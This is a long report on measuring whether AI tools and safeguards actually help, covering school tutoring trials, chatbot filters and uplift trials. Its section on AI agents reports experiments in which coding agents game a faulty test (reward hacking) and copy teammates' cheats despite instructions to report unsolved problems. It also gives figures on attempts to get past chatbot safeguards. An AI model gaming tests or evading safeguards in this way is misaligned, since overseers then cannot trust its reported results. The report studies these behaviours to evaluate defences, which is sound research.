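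Google has reported a much larger gain in Sierra Leone from Guided Learning, a setting in its Gemini chatbot that leads students through a problem step by step. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 maths classes at 12 schools. Half of the classes, chosen at random, were to use Guided Learning in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Students worked in pairs on a shared device, and the teacher set the task and led a discussion afterwards. The other classes had ordinary lessons, but their teachers received the same training.

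Maths scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations more in the classes with Guided Learning, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The 95% interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, 1,423 students took both the first and the last test. The other 19% of students missed at least one of the two, but the researchers found no link between missing tests and having the tutor.

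As in Tennessee, the report gives a larger figure for use, 0.380 standard deviations for students who completed the intended 12 hours. That figure is probably too high because it attributes the whole gain to the 69% of students who reached 12 hours, although a student who stopped at ten presumably learned something too. Many students also went well beyond 12 hours. The report estimates a gain of 0.016 per hour, which would give only about 0.19 for 12 hours.

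The result looks even larger when converted into time. The report equates the gain of 0.258 standard deviations in Sierra Leone with 1.2 to 1.7 years of progress in low- and middle-income countries, where test scores usually rise slowly. Accelerate counted a gain of 0.11 standard deviations in Arizona as three months. At that rate, the gain in Sierra Leone would be about seven months. Comparing products by the "months of learning" that their makers advertise can therefore mislead schools.

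Several things may explain why the effect was larger than in Tennessee. Students in Sierra Leone spent about 15 hours with the tutor in a few weeks, and 97% of messages were on topic. Qualified teachers are scarce there, and most of the Tennessee schools already had other maths software. The classes with Guided Learning also got devices, worked in pairs and followed a set lesson structure, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the AI. Google's own researchers say the teachers' contribution was essential.

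Students who began with stronger maths gained the most. The estimated effect grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation in the starting score. That implies a gain of about 0.45 for a student one standard deviation above the average and 0.06 for one equally far below it. A school could raise its average while its weakest students gained almost nothing. *Evaluation of Whizz Education* (Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern when it tested Maths-Whizz, an AI-enabled maths programme, in 63 schools. Students gained one month of extra progress on average, and those eligible for free school meals gained two.

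Google's researchers had earlier worked with Eedi on a trial in five British secondary schools, described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025). When one of the 165 students got a question wrong, the platform either showed a pre-written hint or opened a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or a Google model called LearnLM, assigned at random for each session. A human tutor checked every message from the model before the student saw it.

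The best measure of learning in that trial was whether students answered the first question on the next topic correctly without help. They did so 66.2% of the time after a session with the supervised AI, 60.7% after one with a human tutor and 56.2% after a written hint. The AI's advantage over human tutors was uncertain (interval −1.4 to +12.4 percentage points), but its advantage over hints was clear. Supervisors changed about a quarter of the AI's messages, most often to adjust the pace so that its questions would not frustrate the student. The unsupervised version that would save a school the cost of a tutor might therefore do worse.

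Eedi and Google DeepMind have since run a trial with 1,525 students in ten schools, measuring progress with a standard maths test. In *Launched*, Eedi promised results in summer 2026, but they do not appear to have come out by early December. Human tutors again checked every AI message, so this trial will not settle how well the AI works alone.

| Trial | Students | Comparison group | Who ran or paid for it |
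|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo (Oreopoulos and Low) | About 2,500 | Usual remedial maths, often with other software | Researchers at the University of Toronto and a consultancy, funded by a foundation, two Canadian research councils and the research network J-PAL. Khan Academy supplied data and guidance |
| AI reading tutor (Robinson and colleagues) | 355 | The same tutor without a human helper | Stanford researchers, funded by Accelerate and other education and research bodies |
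| Guided Learning (*Teaching with Gemini*) | 1,763 | Ordinary maths lessons | Google and its partner Fab AI |
| LearnLM (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*) | 165 | Human tutors, or written hints | Google and Eedi |
| Maths-Whizz (Aston and colleagues) | 10,369 | Usual maths teaching | England's National Foundation for Educational Research, commissioned by the Education Endowment Foundation |

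The makers of the tools ran the two trials with the most encouraging results for generative AI. Google reduced the risk of bias in its Sierra Leone trial by publishing its analysis plan in advance and hiring an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and score the tests. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), an English funder of school research, plans an independent trial of the same tool, Guided Learning, for maths homework in up to 51 schools in 2027.

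### Better practice, worse exams

Teachers can usually see how well students do on exercises while the AI tutor is on. A good score may mean that the student has learned the method or that the tutor has done the work. To find out which, somebody has to test the student without the tutor.

Walker and colleagues summarise an experiment that measured the effect of AI tutoring on about 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Some students practised maths with unrestricted access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, and got better practice grades than students without AI. On a later exam without the tool, they scored 17% lower than the students who had practised without it. A school that looked only at the practice grades would have reported a success. Other students used a version of GPT-4 that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, which largely avoided the harm.

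Newer models are much better at maths, which could make them better teachers or more tempting to copy from. Ordinary chatbots do not always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later.

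How students used the AI seemed to matter. Most used it to explain the material, and they still did better a week later. The 9% who mainly had it write for them handed in better essays on the day, but did no better when they wrote another essay without AI. This comparison is weaker evidence than the overall result because students chose how to use the tool. The essay grades from the first day would not have shown the difference.

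Existing records can also reveal the problem, without a planned experiment. Another study in Stanford's review used 3.2 million student interactions with ALEKS, an online maths platform. The researchers used a difference-in-differences method to compare text problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which were harder to paste. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on text problems when unsupervised. On supervised tests, their odds of answering text problems correctly fell by about 25% relative to graph problems.

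### Why schools could run more trials

Schools can test whether an AI tool makes a difference more easily than most hospitals or police forces can, because their students are already divided into classes and take standard tests. A school can give one class an AI tutor in its timetabled maths lessons, teach another as usual, and use the tests to measure every student before and after. It can repeat the comparison with each year's new students.

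The baseline is especially useful because last year's score predicts this year's so well. For an outcome measured in standard deviations, the earlier sample-size formula becomes

n per group ≈ 15.7 × (1 − R²) / d²

where d is the effect and R² is the share of the variation in scores that the baseline explains. Detecting a gain of 0.08 takes about 2,450 students per group without a baseline. If last year's scores explain 70% of the variation, it takes about 740. Assigning whole classes increases these numbers, as it does with hospital wards, so a trial will usually need a large district or several smaller ones.

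A trial can give every school the product and still have a comparison group. In the Maths-Whizz trial, each school gave the programme to some year groups and not to others, and the choice varied between schools, so every year group could be compared with the same year group elsewhere. EEF's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* describes another trial, of an AI lesson planner, which involved 464 teachers in 108 schools.

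Districts seldom run such trials themselves. Nine of the ten projects that Bronson describes include a study with a comparison group, but the projects had outside funding and researchers. Their worst obstacles were data-sharing agreements, slow ethics reviews and getting partners to cooperate. A district that buys software for the new school year may have to start using it in teaching before the paperwork is done. Buyers and vendors may also have little to gain from a disappointing result.

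Schools don't always stick to the plan. The Khanmigo trial began with 20 schools, but the researchers dropped one because staff had moved students between grades, which violated the random assignment, and another because it had too few staff to run the sessions. Bronson describes an Arizona district that bought a maths tool for struggling students, but teachers used it mostly in ordinary lessons. That may be good teaching, but it makes it hard to tell which students had the tool.

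The British government could build a comparison into its plans for AI tutors in schools. In June it chose six companies to help develop them, according to Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026). It intends to offer the tutors to disadvantaged students, although researchers quoted in Tes's *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) call the evidence base "lacking". If places are short at first, the government could allot them by lottery, as the police could with cameras, and compare how students with and without a place do on tests taken without AI.

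Barshay reports that the University of Maryland had developed an AI assistant for its courses and planned to give it to all 40,000 students, but the provost first asked Jing Liu, a researcher there who also worked on the Goblins study, to test it. In autumn 2025 Liu randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add the assistant to their classes, while the other 15 taught the same courses without it. Students in the classes with the assistant became less engaged and got lower grades.

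## Safeguards on AI models and chatbots

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. They also use separate programs to check what users ask and what the model answers, and employ staff who look for misuse and close accounts. Like a hospital alert or a police camera, each of these safeguards is effective only if outcomes would have been worse without it.

### From a test result to a prevented harm

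Suppose a company adds a filter to its chatbot to block requests for help with making weapons. In a test, the filter blocks 95% of a prepared set of dangerous requests. To work out how much harm it prevents, the company also needs to know how the filter performs against real users, and what the people it stops would otherwise have done:

harm prevented = dangerous attempts × share the filter stops in use × share of stopped attempts that would have caused harm

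If 1,000 people a year try to get dangerous help from a chatbot, a filter stops 95% of them, and one in 500 of those stopped would otherwise have caused harm, the filter prevents about two harmful events a year. If they could all have found the same help elsewhere, it prevents none, even though its test result is the same.

The people a filter stops may be the least dangerous. Suppose that of 1,000 people, 950 are idly curious and 50 are determined. The filter stops 98% of the curious and 20% of the determined, or 941 people in total (94%). But if only the determined would have hurt anyone, it prevents just 20% of the harm.

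Even the test result depends on what the testers count. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, a supplement to a review of AI safety research that governments initiated, cite figures from AI developers on attempts to get past the safeguards of leading models. Attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time. If every try had the same independent chance p of success, then

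1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5, so p ≈ 6.7%

A company could truthfully say either that such a safeguard holds 93% of the time or that it fails half the time. The success rate of attacks had been falling slowly, which is a real improvement in test results.

Companies usually combine several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. If three filters each stop 90% of dangerous requests and their mistakes are unrelated, only one dangerous request in 1,000 gets past all three. If all three miss the same requests, one in ten gets through, and the second and third filters add nothing. A company that tests each filter separately will measure 90% for each one in both cases. To learn what one filter adds, it has to compare the whole system with and without that filter.

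Companies can count the requests they block and the accounts they close, but these counts are proxies, like the number of arrests or sepsis alerts. When someone gives up after a refusal, nothing records the harm that was prevented, just as nothing records that an alert saved a patient from sepsis.

### What the published evidence covers

Most published evidence on safeguards consists of test results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the latest full edition of the government-backed review, found limited evidence on how well safeguards work in real use. Results of pre-release tests don't reliably predict what happens after release, partly because models now more often distinguish tests from real use. The 2025 update had already called the effectiveness of current measures at preventing harm "often uncertain", partly because companies develop and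 release models so quickly that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data on them.

Researchers rarely look at AI systems in use. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) examined papers accepted at ten leading AI conferences from 2020 to 2025, mainly to find out whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities. Of 2,182 papers on AI safety, 93.8% relied on automated metrics and 0.8%, or about 17 papers, drew on deployed systems. Among papers on AI ethics, which covers matters such as discrimination and privacy, 4.8% drew on deployed systems.

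The 0.8% is probably too low. A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, so it would have missed data from deployed systems that an abstract left out. The count also used a narrow definition of safety and excluded reports that companies publish themselves. But even if the count missed half the relevant papers, the true share would be under 2%. A paper can also use data from a deployed system without comparing what happens with and without a safeguard, so the share that measured counterfactual effectiveness must be smaller.

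Companies' own policies could connect test results to harm. By 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks describing how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under those criteria, a company should state the greatest risk it will accept, specify how well its safeguards must work once a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability, and explain why meeting this standard would keep the risk below the limit.

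The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without such a limit, nobody can say whether stopping 95% of dangerous requests is enough. The low scores partly reflect how new these documents are. A company that adopted the best commitment from each of its peers would have scored 54%. Stelling and colleagues rated what companies had written down, and a company might do more or less than its framework promises.

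Some companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. This is a counterfactual comparison, but it can mislead when several companies make it. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models without safeguards, and users can switch freely between them. Adding safeguards to only one model would prevent no harm, because anyone it refused could use the other. Each company could truthfully say that its safeguards would make no difference, although safeguards on both models might prevent a great deal of harm. The effect of a safeguard therefore depends on what other companies do, and a trial at one company can't measure the effect of a rule that covers all of them.

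### When nothing has gone wrong

Some harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon, are so rare and severe that a company hopes never to have a case to count. A clean record is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. If each of n cases has a chance p of going wrong, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest value of p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time, set

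(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If nothing has gone wrong in n cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

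A filter that blocks all 1,000 dangerous requests in a test could therefore still miss three in every 1,000. If people make 100,000 such requests a year, 300 could get through. The rule also assumes that the test requests are like a random sample of the real ones. People who want to get past a filter look for its weak points, so the true miss rate may be higher.

The same rule applies to years, so three years without a catastrophe are consistent with an average rate of one a year. Suppose that without safeguards a certain kind of attack would happen once every 20 years on average. It would take 60 years without an attack to show that safeguards had lowered that rate, and by then nobody would be using the same models or safeguards. The rule of three also gives only the highest plausible rate with the safeguards in place, so it can't show whether a company had no attacks because its safeguards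 worked or because nobody was going to attack anyway.

### What an uplift trial measures

Researchers can't wait for catastrophes, but they can measure whether an AI model makes people better at the kind of work that a catastrophe would require. An uplift trial compares what people can do with a model and without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that safety research needs many more of them. In red-teaming, the more usual method, testers try to get a model to produce harmful material. Vaccaro and colleagues say that red-team reports seldom measure what the same people could have done with ordinary tools such as a search engine. They propose reporting uplift as a ratio:

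uplift = performance of people with AI / performance of people without it

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. If nobody can do the task without AI and somebody can with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave each of them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants used safe materials to work on five tasks that together resemble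 making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The uplift ratio was 0.79, but its 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might have made people much less likely to succeed, or raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%.

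The trial had low statistical power because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a trial would need about 320 people per group to have 80% power to detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

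Other results suggest that AI gave some help. In the task of growing human cells, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The people with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate in 21 of them. An analysis that pooled all five tasks put the uplift for a typical task at 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison would have been if more people had succeeded.

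Participants' opinions were again a poor guide to AI's effect. During the trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

Whether this trial is reassuring depends on how much uplift would be dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues warn against treating a non-significant result as evidence of safety. They recommend that researchers name the smallest worrying effect in advance and test whether they can rule it out, much as the Swedish mammography trial did with its 20% margin. They give a fivefold uplift as an example. The trial by Hong and colleagues would pass that test, since its upper limit was 2.62, but it would fail if the smallest worrying effect were a twofold uplift.

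Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend statistical power of at least 95%, rather than the usual 80%, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Using 95% changes the 7.84 in the formula to about 13, so a trial would need two-thirds more people.

The trial's results apply only to the models of mid-2025, and AI companies have since released far more capable ones. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and preparing a new trial for each release would take too long. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from a model's scores on standard tests and running trials only for spot checks and worrying cases. But researchers would need many trials to establish how scores relate to uplift, and in Hong and colleagues' trial, models that did well on biology tests gave novices little measurable help.

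### What the safeguard takes away

An uplift trial like this one measures the risk that a model adds. Hong and colleagues used models without the separate safety filters that companies can add, so their trial could not show what such filters achieve. For that, a trial needs a group that uses the same model with its safeguards on:

risk the model adds = success with the unprotected model − success with the internet alone

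risk the safeguard removes = success with the unprotected model − success with the protected model

Suppose that 6% of people succeed at a dangerous task with the internet alone, 15% with a model that has no safeguard, and 8% with a model that has one. The model adds nine percentage points of risk, and the safeguard removes seven of them, leaving two. Testers who knew only that the safeguard refused most dangerous requests could not have worked out any of these figures.

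If a model adds no risk, its safeguards have none to remove, however well they do in tests. An uplift trial is therefore a sensible first step, and it costs less than a trial with three groups. In the example, about 320 people per group would be enough to detect the seven points that the safeguard removes. Detecting the remaining two would take about 2,550 per group, so a company would find it much easier to show that its safeguard helps than to show that it is sufficient.

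Trials can also make a good safeguard look useless. Ethics committees will not let researchers ask volunteers to make a weapon, so trials use safe tasks that require similar skills. A good safeguard should allow these tasks, because scientists do them every day. It may therefore hardly ever intervene in a trial, even if it would stop a real attempt. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers measure how similar tasks are, and rely on a safe task only if results on it have predicted results on comparable tasks. However, nobody can check whether results on the safe task predict results on the real one.

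### Protections for teenagers and people in distress

Other harms are common enough to count. Many teenagers and people who are lonely or in distress use chatbots. Bengio and colleagues (2026) report that AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing loneliness and less contact with other people. Protections for such users include replies that refer them to a crisis line, parental controls, and age checks.

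The quality of a chatbot's replies to users in crisis is the easiest thing to measure. A company can write test messages from imaginary users in distress and ask clinicians to rate the chatbot's answers. If the share of bad answers falls from 20% to 5%, the chatbot has improved. But the ratings don't show whether real users got similar answers in long, rambling conversations, or whether anyone who read a good answer called the crisis line or felt better the next day.

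Evidence from Bengio and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that models with good test results are also reliable in real use. They describe a study in which researchers trained models to sound warmer and more empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming a user's false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard tests as the more reliable versions. In another study, models with strong test scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real medical interactions. Both studies examined the models' behaviour, so they don't show how many people were harmed.

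Companies can easily count how many families use parental controls, but comparing teenagers whose parents switch them on with other teenagers would bring back selection bias. Those parents may be more attentive or already worried about their child. To avoid this, a company could send a reminder about the controls to a random half of parents. If the reminder raised use from 5% to 15%, its average effect across all families who received it would be a tenth of the effect of using the controls, so the trial would need about 100 times as many families as one that could switch the controls on directly.

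An accurate age check can fail to reduce harm if the teenagers it blocks move to a more harmful service. Suppose a service harms two in every 1,000 teenagers who use it. It then shuts out all teenagers, and 40% of them move to a rival that harms five in every 1,000. The rival would harm two of every 1,000 teenagers shut out, the same rate as before. In the service's own records, harm to teenagers would have fallen to zero, so an evaluator would have to follow the teenagers who were shut out, just as a fair test of cameras in Croydon would have to count crime on the surrounding streets.

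The worst outcomes, such as suicide, are rare enough that a trial would need millions of people. If a protection lowers the rate of some severe harm from 1 in 100,000 users a year to 1 in 200,000, the sample-size formula gives

7.84 × (0.00001 + 0.000005) / 0.000005² ≈ 4.7 million per group

The largest chatbot services could run a trial of that size, though no hospital or school district could. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week.

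Following millions of people would be difficult, because a chatbot company can't see what happens after a conversation ends. It would have to ask users or, with their consent, link their accounts to health records. But it could follow only the users who show signs of a crisis. Suppose the software detects such signs in one user in 1,000, and all of the severe harm happens to these users, affecting 1 in 100 of them without the protection and 1 in 200 with it. Detecting that difference would take about 4,700 of these users with the protection and 4,700 without it. The company would have to monitor the conversations of some 9.4 million users to find them, but it would need outcomes for only 9,400.

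A fair comparison would require the software to flag people the same way in both groups, as MetroHealth's did when it logged sepsis alerts without showing them to staff. Here, though, the researchers would be withholding a response while knowing that someone might be in danger.

### Whether a company may withhold a protection

Doctors accept a randomised trial when they don't know which of two treatments is better, and the same principle would allow many trials of chatbot protections. It would be wrong to refuse all help to people who mention suicide in order to see how many die, but a company could respond to everyone in distress and randomly vary the response. One version might give the number of a crisis line straight away, while another might first ask what has happened. The company could then learn which version does more good.

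Safeguards can also do harm. If a chatbot abruptly changes its tone, a teenager might feel rejected and end the conversation, and an alert to parents might stop a child from confiding in anyone. When a company isn't sure whether a safeguard helps, a trial exposes fewer users to a possible mistake than introducing it for everyone. An independent committee can also stop the trial early if one group is clearly doing worse.

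When a protection is very likely to help, a staggered roll-out in random order is easier to defend, because everyone eventually gets the protection. Companies often release new features in stages anyway, so a random order need not delay anyone by much. But a short delay leaves less time for harm to occur, so detecting a difference takes more people. If the severe harm described above affects 1 in 100,000 users a year, it affects about 1 in 1.2 million in a month. Detecting a halving of that rate during a one-month delay would take about 56 million people per group, compared with 4.7 million over a year.

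A company studying rare harms therefore has to choose between a long delay and an enormous trial. More common outcomes can be studied with a shorter delay and a smaller trial. Suppose 5% of teenagers report severe distress in a given month, and a protection lowers that to 4.5%. A one-month delay with about 28,400 teenagers per group would be enough to detect the difference, and even a medium-sized service could manage that. The company would have to ask both groups the same questions and try hard to get replies from those who had stopped using the chatbot, since they may be the ones it helped or hurt most.

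### Measures for AI agents

Safeguards on AI agents are easier to test because copies of a model can replace the people in the trial. A researcher can run the same model on the same task many times, with and without a safeguard. This comes close to observing how one patient would fare both with and without a treatment, which no hospital can do. Nobody has to give consent or go without protection, and a session takes far less time and money than two months in a laboratory.

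In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used this advantage in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents wrote code for problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions told agents to report any problem they could not solve and forbade writing code only to pass the test, a kind of cheating that researchers call reward hacking. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. The share was 94% when agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work that showed a cheat marked as accepted.

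As a safeguard, Vaid added an AI reviewer to reject cheats. It approved only one of 172, which made it nearly perfect by the usual measure of accuracy. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record (34%) cheated too, even though in nearly every case the record showed that the reviewer had rejected it.

Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. This is right in the sense that rejection doesn't bring cheating back down to the few per cent seen when the record held only honest work. But in the other experiments about 96% of agents copied a cheat marked as accepted, so a reviewer that turns acceptances into rejections probably prevents a lot of copying. The size of this effect is uncertain because the experiment with the reviewer had no matching group without one.

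Vaid tested other measures by changing one thing at a time.

| Measure (Vaid) | Agents who cheated without it | Agents who cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| A line in the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| An honest agent's note in the record | 96% | 93% |
| An honest agent's warning in the team chat | 64% | 21% |
| One chat warning, in a team of six others with one cheat | 76% | 15% |
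| Two chat warnings, in the same kind of team | 76% | 3% |
| Warnings from honest agents in networks of 256, after three rounds | 30% | 12% |

A warning in the team chat prevented most of the cheating, while a note from an honest agent in the shared record had almost no effect. The timing of the warning also mattered. If the record had not yet marked the cheat as accepted, 20% of agents cheated after a warning, compared with 82% after the same warning if it had. These results would have been hard to guess, and a company that only counted the warnings its agents sent would not have discovered them.

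The effect also depends on the model. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so a safeguard against copying would have had no copying to prevent in this setting. A measure tested on one model may not have the same effect on the next, but a company can repeat the experiment quickly.

Agents that see one another's work can't be treated as independent cases. In the large networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A safeguard given to half of the agents in a network would partly protect the other half too, so a company measuring its effect would have to give it to some whole networks and not others, as a hospital assigns whole wards. Vaid ran 12 networks with more than 9,000 counted agent sessions, but still had little statistical power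 to tell whether cheating spread further in one kind of network than in another.

The experiments were artificial, since Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The experiments don't show how often agents cheat in a company's daily work or what damage it does. But a company that runs thousands of agents could apply the same method to real work. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would stop them from spreading. If 34% of agents cheat when rejected cheats stay in the record, about 100 separate agents per group would be enough to detect a fall to 17%.

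### Acting before the evidence arrives

For the most severe harms, a company or government may have to act without evidence on outcomes. Stelling and colleagues point out that older high-risk industries became safer gradually, by learning from accidents. This approach does not work if the first accident could be irreversible or worldwide, as with a biological weapon or an AI system that escapes human control.

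A simple calculation supports acting early. Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million a year and the disaster it is meant to prevent would cost £100 billion. The safeguard is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of disaster by more than

£10 million / £100 billion = 1 in 10,000

No evaluation could detect a small change in the rate of a very rare disaster. By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 years without a disaster to show that the annual rate was below one in 10,000. If organisations required proof that a safeguard against such disasters worked before adopting it, they would have to reject every one, including the effective ones.

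This argument can justify almost anything, which is its weakness. If a disaster is bad enough, somebody can always claim that their preferred measure makes it one part in 10,000 less likely. Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma, in which waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm, while acting too early may entrench measures that don't work. Safeguards can also do harm that is easy to overlook. A filter that refuses a vaccine researcher's question may delay useful work, and a safeguard that doesn't work may lead a company to believe it can safely release a more dangerous model.

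In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added stronger protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help people make biological weapons. When Hong and colleagues tested models from the same three companies that summer, they found no significant uplift on the core tasks. This does not show that the precaution was a mistake, because the companies did not have those results when they decided, the trial could not rule out that the models doubled novices' success, and models have improved a great deal since.

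The case for acting early is strongest when the harm, such as an epidemic, would be irreversible and the safeguard, such as a filter, could be loosened if it turned out to be useless. A company that acts early still needs evidence. If it can't measure how many attacks its safeguards prevent, it can measure how much its model helps novices with and without the safeguards, and how often they obstruct honest users. It can also say in advance which results would lead it to tighten or drop them. The argument is a much weaker excuse for a chatbot company that has never checked whether its protections help teenagers, since distress is common enough to measure and a staggered roll-out need not leave anyone unprotected for long.

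Some precautions don't depend on predicting which disaster will happen. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026), a post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes how governments that can't estimate how likely or severe a harm will be can still reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread, and stay able to adapt as knowledge improves. Governments can test some measures of this kind without waiting for a disaster. For example, an exercise can show how quickly hospitals and laboratories would recognise an unusual infection, and running it in regions with and without a new warning system would show how much time the system saves.

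## Why the comparisons were not made

Some organisations compared outcomes with and without their AI tools, and others had equally good opportunities to do so but did not. The table lists the main cases. A null result is a finding of no difference between having the tool and not having it.

| Case | Outcome on record beforehand | Comparison group | Who ran or paid for the study | Who stood to lose from a null result |
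|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert, MetroHealth | Yes | Yes, random | The hospital system | The hospital system and Epic |
| Sepsis alert, San Diego | Yes | No | Researchers at the university that built the alert | The same university |
| AI mammography, Sweden | Yes | Yes, random | A cancer charity and public bodies | Nobody, since "no worse" was the aim |
| AI mammography, Denmark | Yes | No | Danish researchers and the head of the programme | Nobody, for the same reason |
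| Crime forecasts, Shreveport | Yes | Yes, random | The police, with RAND as evaluator | The police, who had built the model |
| Crime forecasts, Los Angeles | Yes | Yes, random | Researchers, most of them tied to PredPol | PredPol |
| Facial recognition, Croydon | Yes | None published | The Metropolitan Police | The Metropolitan Police |
| Copilot, cross-government trial | No | No | The Government Digital Service | Microsoft and the ministers promoting AI |
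| Copilot, Department for Business and Trade | No | Available but not used | The department | Microsoft and the department |
| Draft One, Manchester | Yes | Yes, random | Adams and colleagues | Axon |
| Coding tools, METR's first trial | No | Yes, random | METR | Makers of coding tools |
| Khanmigo, Tennessee | Yes | Yes, random | A foundation, two research councils and J-PAL | Khan Academy |
| Guided Learning, Sierra Leone | Yes | Yes, random | Google and Fab AI | Google |
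| AI help for novices in a biology laboratory | No | Yes, random | Hong and colleagues | No AI company, since "no uplift" is good news |

The table includes only tools that somebody studied, so it makes comparison groups look far more common than they are. Hundreds of hospitals run Epic's sepsis alert, for example, but hardly any have tested it the way MetroHealth did.

The lack of a baseline doesn't fully explain why the comparisons were not made. San Diego, the Danish region and the Metropolitan Police all had a baseline but no comparison group, while METR ran a randomised trial without any record of how long tasks used to take. Fear of a null result doesn't fit all the cases either. Google and PredPol's founders helped to run trials of their own products, and the Danish region switched everyone to AI on the same day even though it had little to fear from a null result.

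### The advocate's choice

The best-known account of why people avoid evaluation comes from foreign aid. Pritchett's *It pays to be ignorant* (2002) models why governments and aid agencies so rarely test their programmes rigorously. The model centres on advocates, who are committed to a particular solution and want it to receive as much money as possible.

An advocate for a programme needs other people's support. Core supporters will back it on weak evidence, because they care about the cause or have a contract to supply the programme. The general public, which pays for most of it, wants some reason to think it works. Hard-headed economists want a randomised trial. The advocate can either pay for a trial or run a pilot and publicise it. A trial may persuade the economists, but if it shows only a small effect, the programme may lose the support of the public, which would have kept paying for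 a promising pilot. A trial therefore appeals only to an advocate who is fairly sure the effect is large.

An invented example applies this to a company selling an alert to 100 hospitals.

| Invented example | Hospitals | Buy if there is no trial | Buy if a trial finds a benefit | Buy if a trial finds none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Middle group | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
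| Sceptics | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 100 | 20 |

If p is the company's own estimate of the chance that a trial would find a benefit, then

expected sales with a trial = 100p + 20(1 − p)

Without a trial, the company sells 80 alerts. Even if a trial costs nothing, it raises expected sales only if p, the probability that the alert works, is above 75%. A company that thinks its alert probably works, with p at 60%, would expect to sell 68 after a trial, so it is better off not running one.

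Whether a trial is profitable depends heavily on the mix of buyers. If 60 hospitals were sceptics and 20 were in the middle group, the company would sell 40 alerts without a trial, and a trial would be profitable whenever p was above 25%. Vendors have little reason to run trials while most customers buy without them.

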